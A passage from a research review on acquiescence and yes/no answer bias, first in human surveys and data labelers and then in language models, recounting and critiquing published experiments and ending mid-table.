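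Personality plays some part, since people's tendency to agree (acquiescence) is fairly stable in the short run. Measurements correlate at about 0.75 when taken one month apart but at about 0.35 when taken four years apart. Acquiescence carries over only partly from one questionnaire to another. On a single occasion, it correlates at 0.34 on average between different sets of agree/disagree items, and at 0.16 between different sets of yes/no items. So a rater who agrees too readily in one task won't necessarily do so in the next.

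One kind of experiment separates a default to agreement from a memory search for confirming evidence. Researchers gave people the options "agree" and "disagree" without any statement and asked them to guess which answer the experimenter had in mind. They guessed "agree" much more often. With no statement, they had nothing to search memory for, so at least part of the preference must have another cause. A search for confirming evidence could still add to the preference when there is a real question, and studies of the thoughts people list while answering do show such a search.

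Low effort probably explains more of acquiescence than status or personality does, but it isn't the only cause. Evaluators can probably expect more acquiescence from people on hard or unfamiliar items, late in a long task, and when respondents have little reason to care.

### Errors that reversed items introduce

An obvious way to counter acquiescence is to reverse half of the items in a questionnaire. In *To reverse or to not reverse Likert-type items*, Vigil-Colet, Navarro-González and Morales-Vives (2020) write that reversed items may also act as "speed bumps" that make people read more carefully, but they warn of several negative effects. In *Using reversed items in Likert scales*, Suárez-Alvarez, Pedrosa and colleagues (2018) call the technique a questionable practice.

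In an ordinary attitude survey, a researcher who sees an unexpected answer to a reversed item can't tell whether the respondent misread it or has an unusual opinion. *Controlling Acquiescence Response Bias by Item Reversals* describes an experiment that avoids this problem. The researchers wrote a description of a fictitious manager using items from a leadership questionnaire, so they knew the right answers. They then asked 150 business students to read the description and fill out the questionnaire about the manager. The students were less accurate when the questionnaire contained reversed items.

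A few careless readers can distort an analysis. Someone who expects every statement to be worded in the same direction may miss the reversed items and answer them all incorrectly. These errors make the reversed items correlate with one another for reasons unrelated to their content, so a statistical analysis may suggest that they measure a separate trait when they share only the direction of their wording.

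Item order also matters, because of the same search for confirming evidence that may contribute to acquiescence. If a job satisfaction questionnaire begins with "I enjoy my work", people tend to think of reasons why they do, which can raise their scores on later items. Starting with "I dislike my work" can lower them. Reversing some items doesn't remove this effect, because either a regular or a reversed item still has to come first.

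Reversing a question therefore replaces one source of error with a mixture of several. Answers to both wordings still provide more information than answers to either alone, but the negated answers aren't an error-free standard for correcting the affirmative ones.

### People who label data

Raters who label data for AI developers are in a similar position to survey respondents. They are often paid crowdworkers, they answer many short questions in a row, and many of the questions are matters of opinion. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested whether the design of the task affects their labels. They recruited 917 Americans through the crowdworking platform Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of five designs. The raters read definitions and examples, then labeled up to 50 tweets each for hate speech and offensive language. Every design covered the same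 3,000 tweets, with three raters per tweet, but the share of positive labels varied:

| Design | Offensive language (%) | Hate speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6 | 26.8 |
| Separate screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 58.8 | 29.6 |
| Separate screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 58.5 | 28.2 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4 | 33.5 |
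| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0 | 31.8 |

The highest hate-speech rate was a quarter higher than the lowest, even though the tweets and definitions were the same. The differences carried over into models when Kern and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each design. For offensive language, the model trained on the single-screen labels disagreed more with the other four models than they did with one another.

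Acquiescence could explain part of this difference, but the evidence is mixed. On the single screen, raters ticked whatever applied or chose "neither", while the other designs asked about each label separately, which gave raters more chances to say "yes". Both labels were more common in the separate designs. But an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), which Kern and colleagues describe, found the opposite pattern for offensive language. Raters found it in 40.0% of tweets on a single screen and in only 33.8% to 35.4% on separate screens.

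Raters didn't say "yes" more often as they tired either, contrary to what the survey literature would predict. Those who labeled all their tweets for one category and then for the other gave fewer positive labels in the second round. The rate for offensive language was 59.0% when it came first and 54.4% when it came second, and hate speech fell from 33.5% to 31.8%. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue made the later labels worse, so tired raters may have been clicking "no". Alternatively, raters may have adjusted their standards after seeing all the tweets once.

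None of the five designs asked the reverse question, whether a tweet was free of hate speech. There is little direct evidence on question polarity in human labeling, so most conclusions about it rely on surveys.

The replication by Cruz and colleagues suggests a rough range for the effect of wording on raters. Suppose 30% of a set of texts are toxic, and raters have the same average gap between wordings as survey respondents. With the 5-point gap of the better panel, they would report about 32.5% toxic when asked "Is this toxic?" and 27.5% when asked "Is this non-toxic?" With a 15-point gap like the one in the original data, the figures would be 37.5% and 22.5%. These are guesses, because rating differs from answering a survey in ways that could widen or narrow the gap. Definitions and examples should reduce uncertainty and therefore acquiescence, but a long batch of similar items gives raters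 more reason to put in less effort.

The gap should be largest for borderline items, where raters are least certain. Kern and colleagues note that questions of opinion also seem more sensitive to wording than questions of fact. That would make "Is this response helpful?" riskier than "Does this response contain a date?"

Misread negations may cause different errors in labeling than in surveys. A questionnaire mixes affirmative and negated items, so a careless reader misses an occasional "not". A rater usually answers one question for a whole batch, and could reverse every label by misreading it at the start. This error is serious but easy to find, because that rater will disagree with the others on nearly every label. Acquiescence is harder to detect because it shifts only some labels and may affect all raters in the same direction.

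That kind of shared error also weakens the comparison between LLM judges and people. If raters and the judge both answer "Is this toxic?" and both lean towards "yes", the shared bias will count as agreement, and the judge will look more accurate than it is. If the judge gets the reversed question instead, some of its apparent mistakes may be errors by the raters.

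## Whether language models lean towards yes or towards no

People usually lean towards "yes", but studies of language models have variously reported a lean towards "yes", a lean towards "no" and no consistent lean. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what the studies compared the yes/no answers with, and much of the rest comes from whether the model knew the answer.

In one of the first reports, Dentella, Günther and Leivada found a yes-bias in 2023 when they asked three language models whether sentences were grammatical. A year later, in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation for acquiescence. They rewrote 176 multiple-choice opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys to ask for agreement with one of the answers. One question originally asked whether the United States was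 more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The new version began "Wouldn't you agree" and mentioned only unity. If models acquiesced as people do, they should have answered "yes" more often than they chose the matching option in the original.

Tjuatja and colleagues sampled 50 answers from each model for each version of a question and found no consistent human-like pattern. Typos, which barely affect people's answers, also shifted the models' answers significantly. But the experiment is a weak test of acquiescence, because "Wouldn't you agree...?" is as ambiguous as "Don't you agree?"

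### Five ways to ask about a contract

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, made that objection and ran a much larger experiment. It used 7,595 questions about legal texts from nine tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Some tasks needed legal judgment, such as whether a contract clause was void, and others were closer to reading comprehension. Five models answered every question in five forms, giving about 190,000 answers. In the task about definitions, the forms were:

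| Form | Question | Answer that means "definition" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | What type of sentence is this? ("Definition" or "Other") | "Definition" |
| Yes/no | Is the sentence defining a term? | "yes" |
| Agree | Do you agree that the sentence is defining a term? | "yes" |
| Negated agree | Don't you agree that the sentence is defining a term? | unclear |
| Disagree | Do you disagree that the sentence is defining a term? | "no" |

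Braun calls the first option in the neutral form A ("Definition" here) and the other one B. In English, switching from the neutral form to the yes/no form raised the number of answers equivalent to B in all five models, by 31% to 203%. The "agree" form had a similar effect. An ordinary bias towards disagreeing could explain both results. The "disagree" form can distinguish that bias from a preference for the word "no", because "no" there means A. Braun reports that "no" became more common in that form in four of the five models, and concludes that models prefer the word "no" in English, whatever it means. In German and Polish, the wording also changed the answers, but not in a consistent direction.

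### Recounting the answers

The "disagree" figures don't support this conclusion, because Braun used the wrong baseline. The paper compares the number of "no" answers in the "disagree" form with the number of B answers in the neutral form. But "no" means A in the "disagree" form, so the right baseline is the number of A answers in the neutral form.

For example, Llama 3.1 8B chose A 2,915 times and B 479 times in the neutral form. If it had kept the same view of every text, it would have answered "no" to the "disagree" question 2,915 times, which Braun's measure would count as a 509% increase over the 479 B answers. It actually answered "no" 1,390 times, which Braun reports as a 190% increase but is 52% lower than the number of A answers.

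The table below repeats this for all five models. The middle three columns count the answers that mean A, out of 3,394 in English.

| Model | Neutral: A | Yes/no: "yes" | Disagree: "no" | Change from neutral to "disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,915 | 2,003 | 1,390 | −52% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2,704 | 1,306 | 734 | −73% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,985 | 2,398 | 1,605 | −46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,768 | 1,263 | 269 | −85% |
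| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,249 | 1,476 | −31% |

All five models answered "no" less often than their neutral answers implied they should. A preference for the word "no" would have made them answer "no" more often.

The lean can be measured without the neutral form, from the share of "yes" answers alone, because "Do you agree...?" and "Do you disagree...?" are roughly a flip pair. On Braun's counts, four models leaned towards "yes", by 13 points (Llama 3.1 8B), 10 (Mistral), 14 (Gemma) and 15 (Llama 3.3 70B). GPT-4o leaned towards "no" by 1 point. This doesn't prove that a tendency to agree caused the four models' lean, because "yes" was always the first of the two permitted answers, and a model that missed the "dis" in "disagree" would also contradict itself.

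These leans depend on whether the main table is labelled correctly. The paper's text and appendix imply that the numbers the table lists as "yes" answers to the "disagree" question were really the "no" answers. The main table is more likely to be correct, because the appendix seems to mark "disagree" answers in reverse. On a task about clauses that restrict contact with customers, it gives GPT-4o an accuracy of 95% in the yes/no form and 5% in the "disagree" form, as reversed marking of good answers would. If the main table is wrong, two models leaned towards "yes" (by 4 and 11 points) and three towards "no" (by 7, 18 and 27). Either way, the models have no shared preference for "no".

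### A neutral question that wasn't neutral

The recount does not explain why all five models chose A less often in the yes/no form than in the neutral form. A was the correct answer to 1,679 of the 3,394 English questions, or 49%. In the neutral form, the two Llama models chose it 86% and 52% of the time, Mistral 80%, Gemma 88% and GPT-4o 63%. So the models already favoured A in the neutral form, most of them strongly, and some of the apparent shift towards "no" comes from losing that preference.

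A preference for the first option could have caused the excess, because A always came first. But the labels also matter. One task was to decide whether each of 1,246 contract clauses belonged to the category "cap on liability", and half of them didn't. The prompt asked what the clause specified about liability and permitted only the answers "Cap" and "Uncapped", neither of which fits a clause about something else. Mistral answered "Cap" all 1,246 times, and GPT-4o did so 1,226 times.

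Without this task, 2,148 English questions remain, and A is correct for 1,056 of them:

| Model | Neutral: A | Yes/no: "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,674 | 1,547 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,458 | 1,073 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1,807 | 1,700 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 940 | 1,054 |
| GPT-4o | 903 | 1,035 |

Without the liability task, the yes/no form raises the number of A answers from Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o. These two models and Mistral answer "yes" almost exactly as often as it is correct, while the other two models answer "yes" far too often. The shortage of "yes" answers in the full data came from the liability task, where GPT-4o missed 414 of the 623 real liability caps. These misses may have more to do with what counts as a cap than with the word "no", since the category also includes time limits on bringing claims.

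Results in the other languages give mixed support for a first-option effect. In German, the first option was "void", which was correct for only 37 of 755 clauses, and every model chose it too often (between 132 and 592 times). In Polish, the first option was "abusive", which was correct for 2,333 of 3,453 clauses, but three of the five models chose it only about 1,500 to 1,600 times. Since Braun never reversed the order of the options, the data can't separate the effect of position from the effect of the labels. Separating them requires a crossed design, which varies each feature independently.

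Braun's experiment shows that the form of a question strongly affects models' answers, with statistically significant changes in all three languages. Models may have favoured the first option in the neutral form, and four of the models may lean towards "yes", but the data don't support a general preference for "no".

### Saying no when the answer is unknown

Better evidence for a lean towards "no" comes from Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*. They tested four models on seven datasets of factual questions, after checking each model's knowledge of the answers. For datasets with short answers, they checked this by asking the question and allowing the reply "Unanswerable". For yes/no datasets, they asked the model to choose between a statement, its negation and "I don't know", and kept only questions where it made the same choice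 with the options in three different orders. They then divided the questions into those the model had answered correctly, those it had answered incorrectly and those where it had replied "Unanswerable" or "I don't know".

Song and colleagues then turned each question into a yes/no question and into a choice between two options with the same meanings as "yes" and "no". For each format they calculated:

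Δ = accuracy when "no" is correct − accuracy when "yes" is correct

A model that always says "no" gets every "no" question right and every "yes" question wrong, so its Δ is 100 percentage points. One that always says "yes" has a Δ of −100. If "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, the percentage of "no" answers is 50 plus half of Δ, so a model with a Δ of 60 points says "no" 80% of the time.

The paper's main measure, the negative bias score, compares the two formats:

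negative bias score = (Δ for yes/no questions − Δ for two-option questions) / 2

The negative bias score is supposed to isolate a preference for the word "no" by subtracting any general tendency to choose the negative answer. But it has the same weakness as Braun's comparison, because a model can also favor one answer in the two-option format. On facts from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, that Llama 3.1 8B knew, its Δ was 1 point for yes/no questions and −46 for two options. Its negative bias score is +23 points even though it said "yes" and "no" about equally often, entirely because it preferred the affirmative option in the two-option format.

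It is therefore safer to look at Δ for the yes/no questions alone. The table gives averages over the seven datasets, in percentage points. The last three columns cover the same unknown questions with a change to the prompt.

| Model | Known | Unknown | Unknown, with relevant text | Unknown, with "I don't know" option | Unknown, with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 64 | 17 | 5 | 54 |
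| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34 | 83 | 41 | −3 | 79 |
| Mistral 7B | −15 | 6 | 7 | −13 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 27 | 15 | 0 | 42 |

Every model shifted towards "no" on facts it didn't know. On known facts, GPT-4o had no lean and Mistral leaned towards "yes". On unknown facts, Δ was positive in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. When a model had a false belief about a fact, the result was generally between those for known and unknown facts. Size didn't determine the lean, since GPT-4o is much larger than Mistral but answered "no" more often.

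Song and colleagues describe this as a shortcut, in which a model answers "no" when it lacks the relevant knowledge. But some of these "no" answers may be sensible guesses. One question asks whether the author of the novel *Elizabeth and After* attended the University of Toronto. Someone who has never heard of the author should probably say "no", because most people didn't go there. "Yes" was correct for about half of the questions made from short-answer datasets, but nothing in the prompt would have indicated that.

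The exceptions are also consistent with guessing. Three of the five combinations where models leaned towards "yes" on unknown questions involved PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. One of these questions is whether a particular protein influences survival in colorectal cancer patients by a particular mechanism. A model might reasonably guess that people ask such a specific question because somebody found the effect.

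Guessing can't easily explain all the results, though. A model that guesses "no" because a claim is unlikely should also choose the negative option in the two-option format. Llama and GPT-4o did the reverse on unknown questions, with a Δ of about −15 points each. In most cases, all the models except Mistral also answered "no" less often when they could select "(A) Yes" or "(B) No" instead of writing the word. This suggests that the word itself has some effect, although position could also contribute, since "Yes" was the first option in the paper's example. Asking the negated question as well would help separate guessing from a preference for the word.

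### Giving the model more to work with

If missing knowledge causes the lean, supplying the knowledge should reduce it. Giving the models a relevant text reduced Δ substantially in three of the four, but not to zero. Qwen still had a Δ of 41 points on questions whose answers were in the text it was given.

The "I don't know" option had a larger effect, because models used it mainly in place of "no". For unknown questions where "yes" was correct, GPT-4o switched to "I don't know" in 62% of the cases where it had said "no" and 34% of those where it had said "yes". This fits the idea that "no" often means "I can't confirm that".

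Adding the option reduces the lean, but it can also lose correct answers even when the model knows the answer. Qwen lost 60% of its correct "no" answers to questions on which it had the right knowledge, compared with 7% for GPT-4o.

Step-by-step reasoning usually increased the negative bias score, and Song and colleagues conclude that it amplifies the bias. But on unknown questions, the yes/no answers moved towards "no" in Mistral and GPT-4o and slightly towards "yes" in Llama and Qwen. Qwen's score still rose because its answers in the two-option format moved further towards the affirmative than its yes/no answers did, with Δ falling from 26 points to −3.

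Reasoning can lead a model to a wrong "no". Without reasoning, GPT-4o correctly answered "yes" when asked whether the author of *Elizabeth and After* had attended the University of Toronto. With reasoning, it identified the author as Matt Cohen but changed its answer to "no", on the grounds that there was no widely available information about his having attended. It treated a lack of confirmation as evidence against the claim. An LLM judge could make the same mistake when it can't verify the response it is grading.

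### Attention to the word "no"

Some of the same researchers had already looked for a mechanism inside the models in *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2024). They turned reasoning problems into questions such as "What is 1+1? Is the answer 2?" and instructed models to reply "Yes" or "No". Most models rejected many correct answers. On rephrased grade-school math problems, Mistral 7B accepted only 16% of the correct answers, while Gemma 7B accepted 84%.

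Language models process text with attention heads, small components that determine how much weight each word gives to the words before it. A model has hundreds or thousands of them. Yu and colleagues measured how much attention each head paid to the words "Yes" and "No" in the instruction while the model was processing the question. Their negative attention score is:

score = sum over the words after the instruction of (a_yes + a_no) × log(a_no / a_yes)

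Here a_yes and a_no are the attention from a word to "Yes" and "No". The first factor is large when the head puts a lot of attention on the two permitted answers. The second is positive when "No" gets more attention than "Yes", zero when they get equal attention, and negative when "Yes" gets more. A head therefore scores highly only if it puts a lot of attention on the answer words, and more on "No" than on "Yes".

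Across four models, the correlation between the total score and the model's confidence in "no" ranged from 0.36 to 0.63. Of the 100 highest-scoring heads, 74% to 80% overlapped between general knowledge, math and logic problems. This overlap suggests that part of the lean is a response to the instruction, regardless of what the question is about.

To correct the bias towards "no", Yu and colleagues collected questions that a model could answer correctly in its own words, then asked the model whether the correct answer was right. When it said "no", they used the question as a training example with the answer "yes". They trained only the attention heads with the highest scores, one at a time, and only the parts of each head that determine where it attends. Since training only on "yes" answers could easily bias the model towards "yes", they undid any change that raised the scores and stopped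 when the total fell too low.

The table gives results for two models on general-knowledge questions (MuSiQue) and grade-school math (GSM8K). The last column is calculated from the published figures, assuming that half of the proposed answers were correct, which roughly fits the reported accuracy.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Approximate share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
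| Llama 3 8B, MuSiQue | 72% → 76% | 56% → 68% | 32% → 42% |
| Mistral 7B, MuSiQue | 65% → 71% | 42% → 59% | 25% → 37% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 54% → 55% | 34% → 84% | 29% → 79% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 50% → 51% | 16% → 78% | 16% → 77% |

On MuSiQue, the training brought the models closer to an equal number of "yes" and "no" answers and made them more accurate. On the math problems, both models were guessing before and after the training, which turned a large lean towards "no" into a large lean towards "yes". Yu and colleagues count this as an improvement because the models missed fewer correct answers, but the models also accepted far more wrong ones. This kind of training may overcorrect on questions a model can't answer, even if it works on those the model can.

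The evidence that these heads cause the lean is reasonable but incomplete. Training randomly selected heads instead gave worse results, so the choice of heads mattered. But some versions of the training improved performance even though the negative attention score rose, so the score isn't a precise measure of the problem.

### Questions that invite agreement

Most of these experiments asked questions fairly impersonally. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) rewrote yes/no questions by replacing words with synonyms or antonyms, or by adding weaker or stronger expressions that sought agreement. Many open and commercial models said "yes" more often when these expressions were added. Replacing a word with its antonym, which should reverse the answer, was particularly likely to make the answers inconsistent.

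This doesn't necessarily conflict with a lean towards "no" on questions a model can't answer. A model can say "no" too often to "Did he attend the University of Toronto?" and still become more willing to say "yes" when the user adds that they are sure he did. But Parikh found that many newer models agreed less when a statement ended in "right?"

Changing the answer format can also make judgments more negative. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) asked models to simulate human judgments of value statements and of the sentiment of texts. The models judged more negatively with two options than with a continuous scale. An evaluator who replaces a rating scale with a yes/no question may therefore get more negative judgments from the same model.

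Evaluators can't safely assume that a model will lean the same way in their evaluation as in another study. Bhatt and Ivanova, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, found that the direction varied with the model family, the dataset and the prompt. Models have also changed since most of these experiments. The ones in Braun's and Song's papers date from January 2025 or earlier.

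Training may affect how strongly a model responds to wording, but it doesn't reliably remove the effect. Tjuatja and colleagues found that when a question invited agreement, the original Llama 2 models were more likely to change their answers than the chat versions, which had additional training on human preferences. Takayama and colleagues traced some of the tendencies they found to the initial training on text, and reported that later training didn't fully remove them.

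## Separating the answer word, its position and the verdict

When a prompt ends with "Answer yes or no", "no" is a particular word, the last option, and the verdict that rejects what the question proposes. A model that answers "no" too often may be favoring the word, its position or the verdict. Most of the experiments described so far can't separate these explanations, because they kept the options in one order or never changed the answer words. Research on moral dilemmas has come closest to separating them.

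### A bias that people didn't share

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares models' moral judgments with people's. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the paper's four studies. In the first, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good. In the dilemmas, the models recommended doing nothing more often than people did, even when acting would have helped more people.

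Doing nothing and answering "no" often go together, so a preference for one can look like a preference for the other. The second study in the preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* had 474 new participants. The researchers reworded the dilemmas so that the same choice sometimes required a "yes" and sometimes a "no". For instance, a question about whether to report a colleague can become one about whether to keep quiet. The models showed both preferences, except GPT-4o, which did not favor "no". People's answers stayed fairly stable. The third study used everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" and again found both biases in models but not in people.

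Cheung told 404 Media that the yes-no bias was surprising because people don't show it. Survey respondents do tend to answer "yes", but mostly when they judge whether a claim is true. A question about what to do contains no claim to agree with, which may explain why people didn't favour "yes" here.

The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a chatbot had both biases. Neither bias appeared in the version without this training or in Centaur, which other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Chatbot training therefore seems to have caused the biases in Llama 3.1, but a comparison within one model family can't show that it causes them in others.

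### Changing one thing at a time

Cheung and colleagues showed that the models' answers depended on which choice "yes" stood for. Their result leaves open whether the word, its position or the verdict was responsible, but earlier work gives reasons to suspect position. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* reports an extreme case in which GPT-3.5 was asked about its political orientation. With the options in their original order, 99.6% of runs chose "strongly conservative", and with the order reversed, 99.3% chose "strongly liberal". In both orders, the model almost always picked the last option. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was also enough to shift models' moral judgments, and they concluded that earlier findings about those judgments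 don't hold up.

Huang built an experiment to measure each influence separately. It uses 20 dilemmas about subjects such as assisted suicide, paying a ransom and killing a tyrant, 19 of them in Cheung and colleagues' original words. In each, the action with better overall consequences conflicts with a moral rule. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered in 23 configurations, which differ mainly in how much step-by-step reasoning they allow. The full set contains 1,353,104 requests. Some Claude models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results cover the other 18.

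Huang estimated each stance from ratings collected with 24 versions of the question. These varied the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), its direction, the wording ("acceptable", "right" or "should") and whether the model rated the action or its alternative. Averaging the ratings gives a stance between −1 (follow the rule) and +1 (take the action). For a given dilemma, a model's ratings typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between versions, while its stances on different dilemmas were spread over at least 1.35. The models therefore had fairly stable views. In the median configuration, random variation between repeats accounted for only 10% of the variation between versions, so repeating one version many times would have missed most of that variation.

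### Splitting the bias into word and position

The yes/no questions came in flip pairs that differed only in the verb, "approve" or "oppose". Define:

p₊ = how often the model favors the action when "yes" favors it ("approve")

p₋ = how often the model favors the action when "no" favors it ("oppose")

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Swapping the roles of "yes" and "no" leaves z unchanged and reverses the sign of b, so z estimates the stance and b estimates the bias. Suppose a model answers "yes" 60% of the time when asked whether it approves of an action, and "no" 80% of the time when asked whether it opposes the action. Then z is +0.4, a moderate preference for the action, and b is −0.2, a bias towards "no". In terms of the four answer patterns, b equals p11 − p00, which is twice the lean.

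At this point b still mixes the word with its position. Huang therefore asked both questions with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first. Reversing the order reverses the effect of position but not the effect of the word:

b (yes first) = word + position

b (no first) = word − position

Half the sum of these two values is the word term, and half the difference is the position term. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, b was −0.91 with "yes" first and −0.48 with "no" first. This gives:

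−0.91 = −0.70 (word) − 0.21 (position)

A consistent model answers "yes" to half of the questions in a set of flip pairs. Sonnet 4.5 answered "yes" to about 5% of them when "yes" came first and 26% when it came last. So it favored whichever option came last, but putting "yes" last removed less than half of its bias against "yes".

The exact split in these figures is uncertain because Sonnet 4.5 often didn't give a usable "yes" or "no". Only 43% of the sets of matching questions had a usable answer to every question. Most of the missing answers were in the versions with "no" first, where the model gave a usable answer to 56% of the "oppose" questions, compared with 98% when "yes" came first.

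### Taking the words away

The word term is also ambiguous because "no" still always rejects the question. A model could score −0.70 because it is biased toward the word "no" or because it is biased toward rejecting whatever it is asked. Separating these two biases requires answers that have no fixed meaning.

Huang used prompts such as "Answer ONLY with a single letter", where A meant yes and B meant no, and swapped the meanings in half of the prompts. Combining two verbs, two meanings for the letters and two orders gives eight versions of each question. Across all eight, "approve" and "oppose" appear equally often, each letter means "yes" equally often, and the affirmative option comes first equally often. A model with no attachment to either verdict should therefore affirm half of the time. Any excess is verdict attachment:

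verdict attachment = 2 × (share of affirmative verdicts) − 1

The table gives the results for all ten models. Reasoning was off except in the two Gemini models, which Huang tested only with reasoning on. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Model | Bias with "yes" first | Word | Position | Verdict attachment (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
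| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.01 |
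| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.03 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.02 |

Four Claude models have a large bias towards "no" but almost no bias towards either verdict. When the word "no" is removed, they reject about as often as they affirm, so the bias seems to be towards the word rather than towards rejecting. Braun claimed to find this answer-word bias in models generally, but here it appears mainly in one company's models, and Sonnet 5, from the same company, leans slightly the other way. Models can also be biased towards particular answer letters. Sonnet 4.5 favored one letter over the other by 0.40, which would have distorted its results if Huang hadn't swapped the letters' meanings.

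GPT-5.6 Luna has the opposite profile. Its yes/no bias of −0.08 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so an evaluator who asked both "approve" and "oppose" would conclude that it was nearly unbiased. But when it answered with letters, it gave the affirmative verdict 71% of the time. Its verdict attachment was in the same direction, between +0.20 and +0.39, with numbers, plus and minus signs, Chinese words for "yes" and "no", and the phrases "I do" and "I do not".

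Luna may be biased toward both affirming and the word "no", in which case the two biases could offset each other in a yes/no question and appear separately with other labels. The results with other answer words don't support this very well. Luna had no clear preference between the Chinese words, and it favored "I do" over "I do not", whichever one meant yes. The bias may instead arise only when the model has to translate its answer into a code, such as a letter. In that case, Luna's yes/no answers would be as unbiased as they look. Huang's data don't show which explanation is right.

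In the July 2026 version of the paper, Huang reported that verdict attachment was about zero in every leading model tested. Huang included newer models in a later revision and found verdict attachment in several of them.

### Reversing the whole question

All of these figures depend on "approve" and "oppose" being exact opposites, but an indifferent model could reject both, which would look like a bias towards "no".

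Huang gives several reasons to doubt that indifference explains the Claude results. The most convincing is that the bias shrank or disappeared when letters replaced "yes" and "no", although the verbs stayed the same. An indifferent model should have kept rejecting both questions. Also, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini both found almost all the dilemmas close, but only Sonnet 4.5 had a large bias.

Huang also repeated the yes/no and label questions on three models with a different kind of reversal. Instead of changing one verb, the new pairs asked about two complementary actions, as Cheung and colleagues had done. If the results described the models alone, they should have stayed about the same:

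| Model | Measure | Approve/oppose | Whole question reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Bias with "yes" first | −0.91 | −0.96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Bias with "yes" first | −0.74 | −0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Word | −0.03 | −0.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Verdict attachment (A/B) | +0.42 | +0.13 |

The Claude models' bias towards "no" grew, so it doesn't depend on the verb "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment fell by more than two thirds, to a level the data can't distinguish from zero, and Luna showed a preference for "no" that hadn't appeared with the other pairs. Huang therefore limits the +0.42 to the approve/oppose wording. That effect is good evidence that a model can pass a simple flip test and still be biased in a closely related format, but it isn't a stable property of Luna.

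### Why easy questions show no bias

Bias varied a lot between dilemmas. When a model had a strong view, both wordings gave the same decision nearly every time. When it was torn, they often gave different ones. Huang describes this pattern with two equations:

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s)

p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

Here θ is the stance from the ratings, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into one half. The susceptibility, m, is how far the question's form shifts the effective stance. Huang calls s the model's decisiveness, although a smaller s means a more decisive model. The smaller s is, the more abruptly the decision switches from one option to the other as the stance crosses zero.

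For Opus 5 without reasoning, the fit for the word term gives m = −0.23 and s = 0.22. On a dilemma where its stance is zero, these values predict that it will favor the action 26% of the time under "approve" and 74% under "oppose", a bias of −0.48. On a dilemma where its stance is +0.7, the predictions are 90% and 99%, a bias of −0.09. The shift in stance is the same in both cases, but it changes fewer decisions on the second dilemma because the model already strongly favors the action.

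An evaluation made up of easy questions can therefore make a susceptible model look robust. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash both had small yes/no biases, but the evidence of robustness is stronger for GPT-5.4 mini. It was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a large susceptibility should have shown up. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three. Relative to its decisiveness, its estimated pull towards "no" was about as strong as Haiku 4.5's (m/s of −1.2 and −1.1), but this estimate is very rough because it rests on so few close cases. GPT-5.4 mini's good result applies only to the words "yes" and "no", because it had a verdict attachment of +0.22 with letters.

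Decisiveness is different from sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Every request used a temperature of 1, but s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 across the fits. Huang could read the answer probabilities of two open models directly. In both, s roughly halved when reasoning was on, while the randomness of the final choice of word matched the temperature setting.

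If m and s describe a model and not just a set of questions, they should predict its bias on new ones. Huang tested this with ten new dilemmas on Haiku 4.5, fixing the predictions before decoding any of the yes/no answers:

| Term | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
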